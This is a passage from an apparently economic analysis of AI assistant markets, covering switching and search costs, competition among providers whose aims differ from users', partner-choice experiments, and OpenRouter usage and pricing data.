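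A casual user who could switch assistants in an afternoon is close to the case in which small switching costs help her, provided that several assistants are about equally good. A firm that has connected an assistant to its invoices is much closer to the case of large switching costs. The disagreement is about the average price. In both Cabral's argument and Farrell and Klemperer's, a user's current provider charges her more than a challenger would.

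### Many sellers and a monopoly price

So far, we have assumed that users know what every provider offers. Peter Diamond showed in 1971 what can happen when they have to find out. Suppose twenty providers sell the same assistant, which costs $10 a month to run and is worth $30 a month to each user. Each provider posts a price, which a user learns only by visiting. Her first visit is free, and each further visit takes $1 worth of effort. She has nothing to move and can leave whenever she likes.

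If all twenty providers charged $10, one of them could charge $10.90. Its visitors would stay, because they would have to spend $1 to save 90 cents. The other providers could do the same, and once they all charged $10.90, one of them could charge $11.80. Prices would stop rising only at $30, because users wouldn't buy at a higher price. No provider would gain by cutting its price from there, because users who hadn't visited it wouldn't know that it had become cheaper. Twenty providers, or two hundred, would therefore charge the same price as a monopolist. A search cost of one cent would lead to that price too, in smaller steps.

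This no longer holds when users see two offers side by side. A provider that charges a cent less than the other gets the user, so if everyone compares, the price falls back to $10.

Usually only some users compare prices. Suppose that two providers each spend $10 to serve a user, and that users will pay up to $30. Half of the users see both prices, and the rest see one at random. A provider could charge $30 and sell only to the quarter of users who see only its price, for a profit of $5 per user in the market. If it undercut its rival, it would sell to three quarters of users and make more than that at any price above $16.67. Neither provider can settle on a price that the other won't undercut, so prices vary between $16.67 and $30. If nine in ten users compare, the lower limit falls to $11.05. Users who compare therefore lower prices for those who don't, but prices stay above cost.

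Being able to compare providers and being able to leave one are separate requirements, and a user can easily meet only one of them. Suppose another user in this market sees every price for free but would lose the equivalent of $5 a month by moving. Her provider can charge her $15. The user in Diamond's market can move for nothing, but she pays $30 because she can't see what she would be moving to.

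Search costs and switching costs look alike in sales records, since both keep customers with their current supplier. Farrell and Klemperer report one attempt to separate them, by Moshkin and Shachar, who studied television viewers. If a viewer faces search costs, her chance of changing channel depends on how much she likes what she is watching. If she faces switching costs, it also depends on what is on the other channels, because she already knows what they are showing. By this test, 72% of viewers behaved as if they had switching costs and 28% as if they had search costs.

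Subscription prices for assistants are easy to look up, so Diamond's result probably doesn't apply to them much. It applies better to things price lists omit, such as how quickly a plan reaches its usage limits, how often an assistant invents a source, and what the provider does with old conversations. A provider that improved one of these might gain few users, for the same reason that Diamond's sellers gain nothing by cutting a price nobody has seen.

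### Quality that users cannot judge even afterwards

A week of use shows a buyer some of an assistant's qualities but not others. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs and medical treatment are standard examples. A patient who recovers doesn't know whether she needed the pills. Much of the help people ask assistants for is also a credence good. A user whose tax return isn't audited doesn't learn whether the assistant's advice was right, and a rash that clears up after she follows its advice might have cleared up anyway.

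Easy switching does not protect quality that users cannot observe, and can even reduce it. Suppose that checking medical answers properly costs a provider $2 per user per month, and that no user can tell whether the provider does it. A provider that stops checking can cut its price by $2, or spend the $2 on a warmer tone. Users who compare carefully and switch freely will then move to it, because its offer is better on what they can see.

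Usually there is some chance of being found out. Let *π* be the chance each month that a user discovers the neglect and leaves, and let *L* be the future profit that the provider would lose with her. Checking is profitable if *π* × *L* is more than $2. If she is worth $60, *π* must be more than one in thirty. As Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler pointed out in 1981, a provider has nothing to lose by cheating if competition has removed all profit, because *L* is then zero. The provider also has nothing to lose if the user is so locked in that she would stay even after finding out. Hidden quality is best between these extremes, when a provider earns enough from its users to want to keep them and they would leave if they discovered the neglect. Independent tests or published incident reports could raise *π*, which would help at any level of switching cost.

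### Can competition make biased assistants useful?

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) ask whether a user can get good advice from providers that all have their own aims. Their example is a doctor who consults medical assistants made by drug companies. Each assistant aims to help the patient get well but also favours its maker's drug. When one company gains from a prescription, its rivals lose, so averaging all the companies' aims cancels out their commercial interests and leaves only the patient's health, which is what the doctor wants.

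The general condition is that some weighted average of the providers' aims comes close to the user's. Write *u*(*a*, *y*) for how good action *a* is for the user when the true state of the world is *y*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) for how good it is for provider *i*. There have to be weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *k*, such that for every action and every state

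| Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *k* − *u*(*a*, *y*) | ≤ *ε*

Each provider commits to an assistant, and the user evaluates them all and picks the best one for her. The theorem is that in any equilibrium she gets at least what a perfectly aligned assistant would give her, minus 2*ε*, even if no single provider is closely aligned with her.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the user's payoff is more than 2*ε* below what a perfectly aligned provider would have given her. Any provider could then win her over by offering the assistant that a perfectly aligned provider would have offered, and she would gain more than 2*ε*. In equilibrium no provider would gain from this change, so the weighted average of their gains is zero or less. The weighted average of their payoffs is within *ε* of the user's payoff both before and after the change, so she can gain at most 2*ε*, which contradicts the assumption.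 Collina and colleagues prove the same bound for a user who consults all the assistants at once, if a perfectly aligned one could have taught her the best action.

How well competition protects the user depends heavily on the range of assistants on offer, because their biases cancel only if they favour different choices. Suppose that every provider gains an extra 0.3 when the user keeps chatting instead of closing the app. No set of weights removes a bias that all providers share. The best choice of *k* splits the error evenly between the two choices, so *ε* is 0.15, and the theorem allows the user to lose up to 0.30, the whole of the bias. Competition among assistants may therefore do more against favouritism toward a sponsor than against flattery or time-wasting, if every provider profits from those.

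The user also has to evaluate every assistant correctly, without effort or expense, and be free to pick any of them. Collina and colleagues do not include switching costs, but one is easy to add. If a user would lose *s* by moving, she will leave her current provider only for an assistant that is better by more than *s*. If she stays, her loss is guaranteed to be no more than 2*ε* or *s*, whichever is larger. With *ε* at 0.05 and *s* at 0.25, she could lose a quarter of the scale even though the market contains nearly everything she needs. The model also assumes that providers commit to fixed assistants. Collina and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that models are expensive to retrain, but they expect it to fit less well as assistants keep more memory between sessions.

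Their experiments test whether such a weighted average exists. In one, they had a language model score 1,000 moral scenarios as a stand-in for a person, then created 100 imperfect copies by rephrasing its instructions. The best weighted combination of the copies had about 52% less error than the best single copy. In another, which used real people's average film ratings as the target, the reduction was 71% to 75%. A plain average did poorly in both cases. Both experiments varied the instructions given to a model rather than comparing products from rival companies with commercial aims. A test closer to the real market compared nine language models' answers to opinion surveys with those of individual Americans, and combinations again did better than any single model. All of these tests measure average error, while the condition in its basic form limits the largest error.

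In simulated markets with up to six providers, the user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and she usually gained a good deal when a second provider joined the first. These results are encouraging for markets with few firms, as long as the firms differ from one another.

### An alternative that few people use

An open-weight model can hold down the price of a closed one even if hardly anyone switches to it. Suppose a firm could run an open-weight model for €3,000 a month. Switching would cost €24,000, or €1,000 a month spread over two years, and the closed assistant's better answers are worth €500 a month to the firm. The closed provider can then charge up to €4,500 a month before the firm gains by leaving. If it would otherwise have charged €7,000, the open model saves the firm €2,500 a month even though the firm never uses it. A small market share for open models is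 therefore weak evidence that they have little effect. Their effect would show in the prices of closed models, especially in price cuts after a good open model appears.

How closely an open model can substitute for a closed one depends on the price of a finished task, and the price per token can be a misleading guide to that. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the quality of an answer as the product of several inputs, including the model's built-in capability, computing power, human work and the tokens used for intermediate reasoning. Within limits, one input can replace another, so a smaller model that reasons at greater length may reach the same answer as a large one. For example, if an open model costs $1 per million tokens and needs three million for a task, the task costs $3, compared with $4 on a closed model that costs $5 per million and needs 800,000.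 The paper also reports that weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. As a firm's own use grows, a given saving per task repays the fixed cost of switching sooner.

The threat of switching to an open model restrains a closed provider only if the provider believes the buyer could switch. A firm with engineers who could make the move can use this threat, as long as the provider knows they could. A household without suitable hardware benefits only if the provider charges everyone the same price or another company runs the open model for it. The threat also restrains the provider only on the things buyers can measure.

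### Four predictions

For users with weak outside options, these models predict four things about assistants and the companies that make them.

1. Terms worsen after commitment. New users get low prices, generous limits and attentive service, and some of this disappears once they have settled in. A price rise is poor evidence by itself, because costs may have risen or the provider may be recovering an earlier discount. It would be more telling if established users' terms got worse while newcomers still received the old ones.

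2. Users who can leave are treated better than those who cannot. Where a provider can tell them apart, it should offer discounts to people who start to cancel and little to those with years of stored work. Where it has to treat everyone alike, the difference should appear between companies, with higher prices or poorer service from those with a large installed base. The prediction fails if captive users do as well as mobile ones at a provider that could easily distinguish them.

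3. Selection acts only on traits that users can compare. Price, speed and a pleasant manner should improve under competition. Care with private data and honesty about uncertain answers should lag behind unless outside tests, law or the provider's own principles support them. If a published test makes a hidden trait visible and providers then improve it quickly, that would count in favour.

4. Providers invest in making departure costly. Since switching costs usually raise profits, firms have a reason to create them, and the best arrangement for a firm is one that is easy to enter and hard to leave. Farrell and Klemperer cite Gillette and its rivals, which tried to make blades that fitted one another's razors and razors that accepted only their own blades. The equivalent for an assistant would be a good tool for importing memories and a poor one for exporting them. But firms sometimes gain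 by lowering the barriers. Buyers who fear being trapped may refuse to sign up, and a company can reassure them by licensing a second supplier or making its product compatible with others. This makes the fourth prediction the least certain, and it should hold best for providers that already have the most users to lose.

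## Experiments with people and animals that can or cannot leave

Customers may stay because they are content or because they are trapped. An experimenter can distinguish these cases by controlling who is free to leave and observing how the other side behaves. Such experiments mostly support the models' predictions about how the option to leave affects the way partners divide a gain. They give less reason to expect people to work out quickly which partner to choose.

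### Dividing money when one side has somewhere better to go

Responders in the ultimatum game get fairly decent offers even when they have no other partner. *Fairness in the multi-proposer-multi-responder ultimatum game* (2025) cites a large review by Oosterbeek and colleagues in which the average offer was 40% of the money. A responder without another partner can still refuse and leave both players with nothing, so proposers may fear a refusal, or they may simply dislike being mean. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a review of what influences responders, lists one study in which people with a better option elsewhere rejected unfair offers, and another in which people who could not punish the proposer accepted them.

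In *Partner choice creates fairness in humans*, Debove and colleagues tested the effect of outside options more directly, with an experiment on partner choice and the division of money. Proposers had better outside options in one condition, responders had better ones in another, and the two sides had equal options in the third.

When people compete to be chosen as partners in experiments of this kind, their offers tend to be very generous or very selfish, so it was hard to see how partner choice could have given humans a taste for equal shares. Outside options might explain it. In an invented example, two people can share $10 if they work together. If the proposer could get $6 elsewhere and the responder $2, both gain from any offer between $2 and $4. If the responder could get $6 and the proposer $2, the range is $6 to $8. If each could get $4, the range is $4 to $6, with the equal split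 in the middle.

The experiment supported the conclusion that partner choice leads to fairness only when outside options are equal. Simulations and a mathematical model in the same paper also supported it, but they are weaker evidence about people because they show only that the conclusion follows if individuals pursue their own gain, as André and Baumard had already assumed. The experiment showed that real people, who bring their own ideas of fairness, also respond to what each side could get elsewhere. This partly answers DeScioli's complaint that nobody had tested the theory's most obvious prediction. DeScioli had asked about the cost of switching, while Debove and colleagues varied which side had the better alternative, but a higher switching cost also makes someone's alternative worse.

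The result also implies that people with better outside options than their partners can get more than a fair share. A bank with four AI providers competing for its business might get very good terms, but those terms would be weak evidence of how the same providers treat a household.

Equal shares may be unfair when one partner has done more of the work. Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, extended the modelling to that case and found that partner choice favours shares in proportion to contribution. But people with little to contribute may do badly when everyone is free to choose partners. *Partner choice in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* describes an experiment with 336 people in groups of eight, whose members differed in how much money they had and how productively they could use it. Partner choice can encourage cooperation among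 equals, but it can also widen the gap between people who start out unequal.

### Fish that swim off and fish that give chase

Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites and dead skin off other fish, which biologists call their clients. Hammerstein and Noë point out that cleaners occasionally cheat by biting clients to eat their mucus. Some client species can visit several cleaning stations, while others have access to only one.

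According to *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making*, when a cleaner bites a client, visitors with several stations to choose from typically swim off, while residents with only one typically chase the cleaner. *The performance of cleaner wrasse, Labroides dimidiatus, in a reversal learning task* notes that visitors are also less likely to return to a cleaner that ignored them last time.

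A client fish that has no other cleaner to go to can chase the one it has. *Region specific changes in nonapeptide levels during client fish interactions* gives some idea of how closely chasing follows bad service. Among ten reef fish placed with a cleaner, those that jolted more often also chased the cleaner more often (a correlation of 0.88). Biologists usually take a jolt as a sign of a bite. Fish that received more cleaning also jolted and chased more, so some of the correlation may only reflect time spent together. The published correlations imply a value of about 0.78 after allowing for the amount of cleaning, which is still high, although ten fish is a very small sample.

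On a reef, it is harder to establish whether visitors get better service because they can leave. Visitors and residents belong to different species, and a cleaner might prefer one species' parasites or another's mucus. In the laboratory, researchers can use a plate of food as the client and remove it to simulate the client leaving. Bshary and Grutter concluded from a cleaner fish experiment in 2002 that partner choice is a driving force in how cleaners and clients divide the payoff. Raihani and Barclay (2016), in *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, cite this work among the evidence that cooperation increases when individuals can avoid bad partners or choose good ones.

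A client's departure can improve a cleaner's service only if the cleaner connects the departure with what it did wrong. Cleaners seem to learn this connection from clients that leave and plates that disappear, but not in every setting. In the reversal learning study, researchers expected cleaners to learn faster if the plate they hadn't chosen disappeared only after a wrong choice, but found no evidence of this. They suspect that the task, which required remembering a location, was too unlike the problems cleaners face on a reef.

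A client's willingness to leave also changes during a visit. *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* models a client that can swim off after each bite the cleaner takes. As the cleaner eats the parasites, mucus becomes more tempting, but the client also has less reason to stay. In the model the second effect is stronger, so the cleaner cooperates more as the visit goes on. By contrast, a subscriber to an assistant that stores its users' conversations has more to lose by leaving as the months pass.

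As in the models, competition can affect the terms of an exchange even if nobody leaves. Hammerstein and Noë report that male long-tailed macaques, which groom females before mating, groom them for longer when more adult males are nearby.

### What choosers reward

Raihani and Barclay tested whether people prefer a partner who is able to give or one who is willing to. They recruited 788 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. About 300 of them were dictators in a dictator game, in which one player divides some money and the other must accept the split. Each dictator had either $2.50 or $0.50 and could send another player half of it or a fifth. A rich dictator who sent a fifth therefore gave $0.50, twice as much as a poor one who sent half. The remaining participants each saw what two dictators had started with and what they had sent,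 then chose one as a partner for a second game in which the chooser would receive the money.

Choosers also knew that the dictators had either a 10% or a 50% chance of swapping fortunes before the second game. The table gives the results for those who chose between a rich, stingy dictator and a poor, fair one. The expected payments assume that each dictator sends the same proportion again.

| Chance that wealth changes | Expected from rich and stingy | Expected from poor and fair | Chose rich and stingy | Chose poor and fair | No preference |
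|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.46 | $0.35 | 37.3% | 49.5% | 13.1% |
| 50% | $0.30 | $0.75 | 12.1% | 73.7% | 14.1% |

In the first row, 57% of those with a preference chose the fair partner, although they could expect to earn 11 cents less by doing so. That majority could easily be due to chance, but even an equal split would be striking, because 90% of those with a preference chose the richer dictator when both had been fair and wealth was likely to last. Apparently, many people who would otherwise have chosen the richer partner were willing to give up about a quarter of their expected earnings to avoid a stingy one. Raihani and Barclay suggest that they meant this as a punishment. Nobody had told the choosers that a rejected dictator would get to play again anyway.

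In the second row, the fair partner was also the more profitable one, and 86% of choosers with a preference picked that partner. Raihani and Barclay argue that fairness matters more to choosers when a partner's ability to provide is unstable. Choosers were right to treat fairness as the more stable trait, since 268 of the 298 dictators sent the same proportion in both games.

Something similar may be true of AI companies. The company with the best model this spring may not have it by winter, while the way it handles private data could stay the same for years. A user who expects the lead to keep changing has good reason to choose a company by its conduct. But she would need to know how each company has behaved, and the choosers in this experiment were given each dictator's record as an exact percentage. The dictators didn't know that anyone would judge them by their decisions, so the experiment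 shows what choosers reward but not whether the prospect of a reward would have made the stingy dictators more generous.

*Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) reports three experiments in which people played a game alongside AI agents, rated them and said which they preferred. How warm and competent an agent seemed affected these preferences beyond what its performance in the game could explain.

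### Choosing between people and bots

*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether people learn who treats them well, in three experiments with 975 participants. In each round, a selector could keep 10 points or invest them with one of two candidates. Before choosing, the selector could ask both candidates one question and read their answers. Invested points tripled, and the chosen candidate decided how many of the 30 to return. Pairings changed every round. In most groups, half of the candidates were people and half were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

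The bots were much better partners than people. In the first experiment they returned 19.1 points on average, while people in the same groups returned 11.4, barely more than the 10 a selector could have kept. The bots' returns also matched their promises more closely. In principle, the bots were easy to recognise, because their messages averaged 120 characters and people's averaged 48. A selector who always picked the longer answer would have chosen a bot in 95% of the rounds that included one.

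Selectors in this experiment didn't know that bots were present and failed to distinguish them from people. They made the best available choice in 57% of rounds, compared with 68% for selectors in groups made up entirely of people. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues tracked these selectors' expectations from round to round in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*. Their expectations of human candidates were about right at the start but became less accurate with experience. By the last round they expected 13.7 points from people and got 9.7, apparently because they attributed the bots' generosity to people.

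In the other two experiments, Jiang and colleagues told everyone that some candidates might be bots, and in half the groups an icon showed which ones were. Selectors at first tended to avoid candidates marked as bots, even though they expected at least as many points from bots as from people. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found a similar aversion in games without partner selection, where people became less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT took over the other player's decisions. But in the partner selection game, the aversion wore off within ten rounds.

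| Candidates' identity | Rounds | Chose a bot | Chose a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | All nine | 41% | 45% |
| Labelled | First two of ten | 36% | 53% |
| Labelled | Last five of ten | 54% | 39% |
| Hidden | Last nine of eighteen | 50% | 41% |

By the tenth round with labels, selectors expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from people, but still underestimated the bots by nearly two points. When identities were hidden, bots moved clearly ahead only in the longer game. Some selectors in that game responded to disappointing partners by keeping their points, more often when their expectations were less accurate.

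Ten rounds is quick, but selectors had unusually good information. After every round they saw the decisions of both the candidate they had chosen and the one they had turned down, whereas a ChatGPT subscriber doesn't find out what Claude would have told her unless she asks it too. The labels also helped, because without them a customer using a travel site's chat window could easily credit a good answer to the wrong company's model.

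The human candidates did not become more generous when they competed with bots. In the ten-round game with labels, they returned less as time went on, which made up for being chosen less often. In the eighteen-round game, their earnings fell in the second half. Jiang and colleagues point out that candidates had no individual reputations. A candidate who returned more improved the standing of human candidates in general but bore the whole cost himself. AI companies can build individual reputations, since users can remember their names and reviewers can compare them.

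Competition did not make the bots generous either. They couldn't learn from earlier rounds and had no use for points, so GPT-4o would presumably have returned about as many points to a selector who had no choice of partner. Five other leading models behaved much the same way under the same instructions, which suggests that the generosity came from how companies train them. The experiments show that users can come to prefer the partner who treats them better. But no company lost anything when selectors turned its bots down, so the experiments cannot show whether that preference would lead companies to improve their bots.

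### Leaving with nothing to lose

Debove and colleagues set the outside options themselves, so they could attribute differences in offers to those options. This is rarely possible with sales records, because customers who can leave easily usually differ from the others in size, skill and much else. But the experimenters got this control by using a game that leaves out most of what a real customer has at stake.

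The sums were small. A chooser in Raihani and Barclay's experiment could receive $1.25 at most, and Jiang and colleagues paid bonuses of up to £9. Raihani and Barclay note that online studies with low stakes generally give results like those from more traditional settings, which is somewhat reassuring. But it is easier to reject a stingy partner on principle when that means losing 11 cents than when it means losing a month's work. Higher stakes could therefore make choosers less willing to pay for fairness. They could also make choosers better at finding good partners, by giving them more reason to study the candidates carefully.

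The more serious omission is a shared history. Jiang and colleagues were studying how partnerships begin, so they made sure that the same three players never met twice. A selector could therefore change partners without losing anything she had built up. In this respect, the resident fish resemble a long-standing user of an assistant more than the human participants do.

A small change to the game would bring it closer to a market with switching costs. Suppose a selector's 10 points triple with a new partner but quadruple with one she has used for five rounds, because that partner has learned how she works. A new bot would have 30 points to divide, returning about 19 and keeping 11. The old partner has 40. If it also returns 19, it keeps 21 and she gains nothing by leaving. The partner then gets the whole benefit of their history, although she did part of the work. Some selectors might leave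 anyway, much as Raihani and Barclay's choosers gave up money to avoid a stingy dictator. An experimenter could vary the value of the history and measure how far the old partner's returns fall before selectors leave.

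## What usage records show about concentration and switching

Records from real markets cover customers with much more at stake than the players in a laboratory game. They can show how many companies share a market, how often the leaders change, and what happens to a product when a rival appears or a price changes, but they seldom show why a customer stayed.

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four companies of equal size score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same score. The index doesn't measure whether customers can leave. Four equal companies would score 2,500 even if none of their customers could switch, and a market would score 10,000 if everyone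 freely chose the same company.

### Leaders that last a few months

The most detailed records come from firms that buy models through an API. Demirer and colleagues collected figures from the aggregator OpenRouter for 2025, and combined them with Microsoft's records of firms that used its cloud service, Azure, between July 2023 and June 2025. (A 2026 version by Demirer and colleagues in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* draws only on OpenRouter, so the Azure results rest on the working paper of December 2025.)

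The leading models and companies on OpenRouter changed quickly in 2025. The ten most popular models in December handled about 60% of all tokens that month, up from about 30% in September, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic's share reached half of all tokens early in the year, Google's passed 40% by midyear, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a large share in late August with a programming model called Grok Code Fast 1.

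Customers in this market seem to leave easily, but many of them moved to a newer model from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Fradkin (2025) found the same pattern puzzling in *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier study that the larger one replaced. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 per million tokens, compared with $3 for Claude 3.7, and scored 72.9% on a programming test, compared with Claude's 60.4%. Switching between them on OpenRouter took little work. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the test missed, that its users may have trusted the brand, or that their programming tools may have worked better with it.

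Other launches brought in new use. xAI subsidised Grok Code Fast 1, and the programming app Roo Code offered it free. The model won a very large share within a week, but use of Claude 4 Sonnet kept growing at about its earlier pace, so Anthropic's share fell without any visible loss of business. The free launch fits Farrell and Klemperer's prediction that companies will offer bargains to new customers, although a company might also give away a good product just to get people to try it.

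Within a single kind of work, OpenRouter's customers relied on few companies. In many categories, including programming, health and marketing, the HHI was between 3,000 and 5,000, equivalent to a market split equally between two or three companies. In translation it was close to 8,000. It was much lower for all uses together because different companies led in different categories. A developer looking for a programming model therefore had fewer popular alternatives than the total of 651 models that had appeared on OpenRouter by December suggests.

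The index was about the same whether it counted models or companies. This suggests that each company had one main model per task, so a customer who wanted a popular alternative usually had to go to another company. Demirer and colleagues conclude instead that the models used for a given task often came from one company, but in that case adding each company's models together would have raised the index.

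Concentrated categories did not always have high prices. Translation was the most concentrated category and one of the cheapest, at $0.17 per million input tokens, compared with $1.40 for search-engine optimisation. Translation customers mostly used modestly capable models that many companies could offer, so the leading supplier would probably have lost them if it had raised its price sharply.

### Cheaper models that customers leave alone

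A developer on OpenRouter can usually switch models by changing the model name in the software's requests. Switching the company that hosts an open-weight model is even easier, because the model stays the same. If hosts of the same model were perfectly interchangeable and customers checked prices all the time, a host that charged slightly more than the others would lose nearly all its customers.

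Demirer and colleagues found that a host that raised its price by 10% lost about 11% of its usage. Some hosts' prices for identical models also differed widely. Hosts vary in speed and in how they handle customers' data, and the estimate captures only short-run reactions. OpenRouter's software also makes some of the choices between hosts. Even so, the response is weak for a market where switching is so easy. Diamond's argument about search costs may explain part of it, since a developer who doesn't check prices this week won't react to them.

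The price gap between open and closed models is much larger, with open models costing about 90% less after adjusting for scores on a set of ability tests. Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens was about a quarter in January 2025, peaked at 45% in August, and was about a quarter again in December. The paper's introduction gives their share as consistently below 30%, which seems inconsistent with the August peak. On either figure, most use stayed with closed models, which cost far more for the same measured ability.

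Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimated how much customers could have saved by switching from a closed model to an open one whenever the open one had better test scores and a lower price. Average prices would have fallen by more than 70%. Customers on OpenRouter alone would have saved between $104 million and $146 million in 2025. Scaled up to the whole market, the estimated saving was $24.8 billion, and other methods gave figures from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. These market-wide figures are much less certain, because OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market and its customers are unusual.

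The missed saving is also a poor measure of lock-in. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average, so a firm might pay $6,000 a month for a closed model when it could pay $1,000 for an open one. If the closed model is worth at least $5,000 a month more for the firm's work, the firm has chosen the better product. If the open model would serve it better overall but the firm stays to avoid rewriting its instructions and retesting its software, it is locked in. If nobody at the firm has looked at open models, the obstacle is a search cost. Nagle and Yue list switching costs, trust in a brand, reluctance to use foreign models and lack of information as possible reasons for the missed saving, and say they can't separate them.

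Customers who did switch tended to stay with the same type of model, open or closed. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, used weekly figures from August 2025 to February 2026. Prices of individual models hardly changed, so he grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and cheap products, which gave 20 products whose average prices did change. He fitted a demand model in which open products could compete more closely with one another than with closed ones.

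When the price of one product rose by 10%, use of a typical product in the same group rose by 1.26%, and use of a typical product in the other group rose by 0.08%. The first effect is about fifteen times the second, with a statistical uncertainty range of 10 to 49 for that ratio. On these figures, open models put little pressure on the price of closed ones, at least for the modest price changes that occurred. A customer who ignores a small change may still switch when the gap is large enough to justify a month of testing.

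Lisk also estimates that a product loses about 7.8% of its use when its price rises by 10%. This estimate is less certain because it depends on an assumption about how much use takes place outside the listed products. Changing that assumption from a half to a third raises the loss to 11%. If 7.8% is right, a company could increase its revenue and spend less on computing by charging more. Companies may be holding prices down to attract customers who will bring in money later, the investment motive that Cabral describes. The estimate may also be too low.

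### A price that stays the same

Posted API prices show little sign of the worsening terms that models of switching costs predict once customers have settled in. Demirer and colleagues found that most of the closed models they tracked from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale. Customers who moved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet got a better model at nearly the same price.

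But a constant price can become a bad one when market prices fall. The lowest price for ability at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, fell about a thousandfold in two years. A firm that connected an old model to its invoices and never reconsidered the choice would pay the same amount each month, while a new customer could buy equal ability for a tiny fraction of that. The provider's costs would probably fall too, so it would earn more from the firm's inertia every year without raising its price.

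OpenRouter's figures can't show how many firms are in this position. They also leave out the prices that large customers negotiate privately, and a provider would find it easier to treat established buyers differently in those negotiations.

### Early customers who stay

Some of OpenRouter's customers keep using the same model. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z, examined records of more than 100 trillion tokens. It grouped each model's users by the month they started using it and counted how many were active in later months.

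Most groups of people who started using a model in the same month shrank quickly. But about 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active five months later. People who started later left much faster. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, only the group that started in July 2024, the launch month, stayed in large numbers. No group did so for Gemini 2.0 Flash or Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick.

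Aubakirova and colleagues compare this to Cinderella's slipper. Sometimes a new model is the first that can do a particular job, and customers who had been waiting for one build their software around it and then have little reason to switch. The explanation is plausible, but it combines satisfaction with a model that fits well and lock-in from software that is expensive to change. The records don't include customers' prompts or the models' answers, so it's impossible to tell from them which matters more.

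Early and late starters may also be different kinds of people. Someone who adopts a model in its first month may have a demanding task in mind, while someone who starts in the fourth may just be trying things out. Late starters also have less time before a successor comes out. A customer who moved from Claude 4 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 would count as having left the first model, even though she stayed with Anthropic, so the figures probably exaggerate how often customers leave companies.

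DeepSeek, a Chinese maker of open models, lost active users in several groups and regained some of them a month or two later. Aubakirova and colleagues think the returning users had tried other models and found DeepSeek better for their purposes. If so, they did what partner choice requires, and returning was easy because they already knew how to use the model.

### From 62% to 23% in six months

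The position of the large American companies on OpenRouter changed greatly in 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at the Bank of Italy, gives weekly estimates for the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens (trillions) | Closed models of the four US companies (trillions) | Their share |
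|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Taboga concludes that customers are not permanently attached to closed models. Between January and July 2026, use of models other than the four companies' closed ones grew more than fifteenfold, which shows that open models were not bound to remain a niche.

Yet use of the four companies' closed models nearly tripled in the same six months. Possibly none of their customers left, and almost all the change came from new work. It is equally possible that half their customers left and the rest used nearly six times as much as before. Token totals don't show which happened, because software that works through long tasks by itself can multiply one customer's use within weeks.

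A share of tokens is also different from a share of revenue. In 2025, open models cost roughly a sixth as much as closed ones. If all other models were that much cheaper than the four companies' closed models, the four companies would still collect about 64% of the revenue with 23% of the tokens. They could lose most of the cheap, high-volume work and keep most of the income that pays for new models. Whether such a loss would lead them to treat customers better depends on which work they lost and how much they had earned from it.

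### Why these customers are unusual

All of this happened among the customers who can switch most easily. A firm that uses an aggregator connects its software only once, pays one bill and can see hundreds of prices in one place. Many of OpenRouter's customers are young companies that make apps. They usually store their users' conversations in their own systems and send the relevant parts with each request, so they keep the history when they change models.

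OpenRouter's customers also chose a service that lets them switch between models. OpenRouter charges a 5.5% fee when customers buy credit, and a firm certain it would only ever want Claude could avoid that fee by buying from Anthropic. Customers who pay for the ability to switch are likely to use it. Firms with large commitments to one supplier mostly buy elsewhere, as do firms with strict rules about where their data may go.

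Developers who use OpenRouter can switch models by changing a name in their software, so evidence that they stay with a model is more informative about other customers than evidence that they move. If these developers pass up large savings, a hospital with a two-year contract is unlikely to switch faster. But their rush toward open models in 2026 doesn't show that the hospital could do the same. OpenRouter's figures could also understate how far open models have spread, because the firms most committed to these models can run them on their own machines, and that use never appears on OpenRouter.

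Buying a closed model from a different seller doesn't usually lower the price. Demirer and colleagues found that companies offering the same closed model charged almost identical prices, probably because their contracts with its maker require this. A firm unhappy with Anthropic's own platform could buy Claude from Amazon, but it would pay about the same.

### Several models from one supplier

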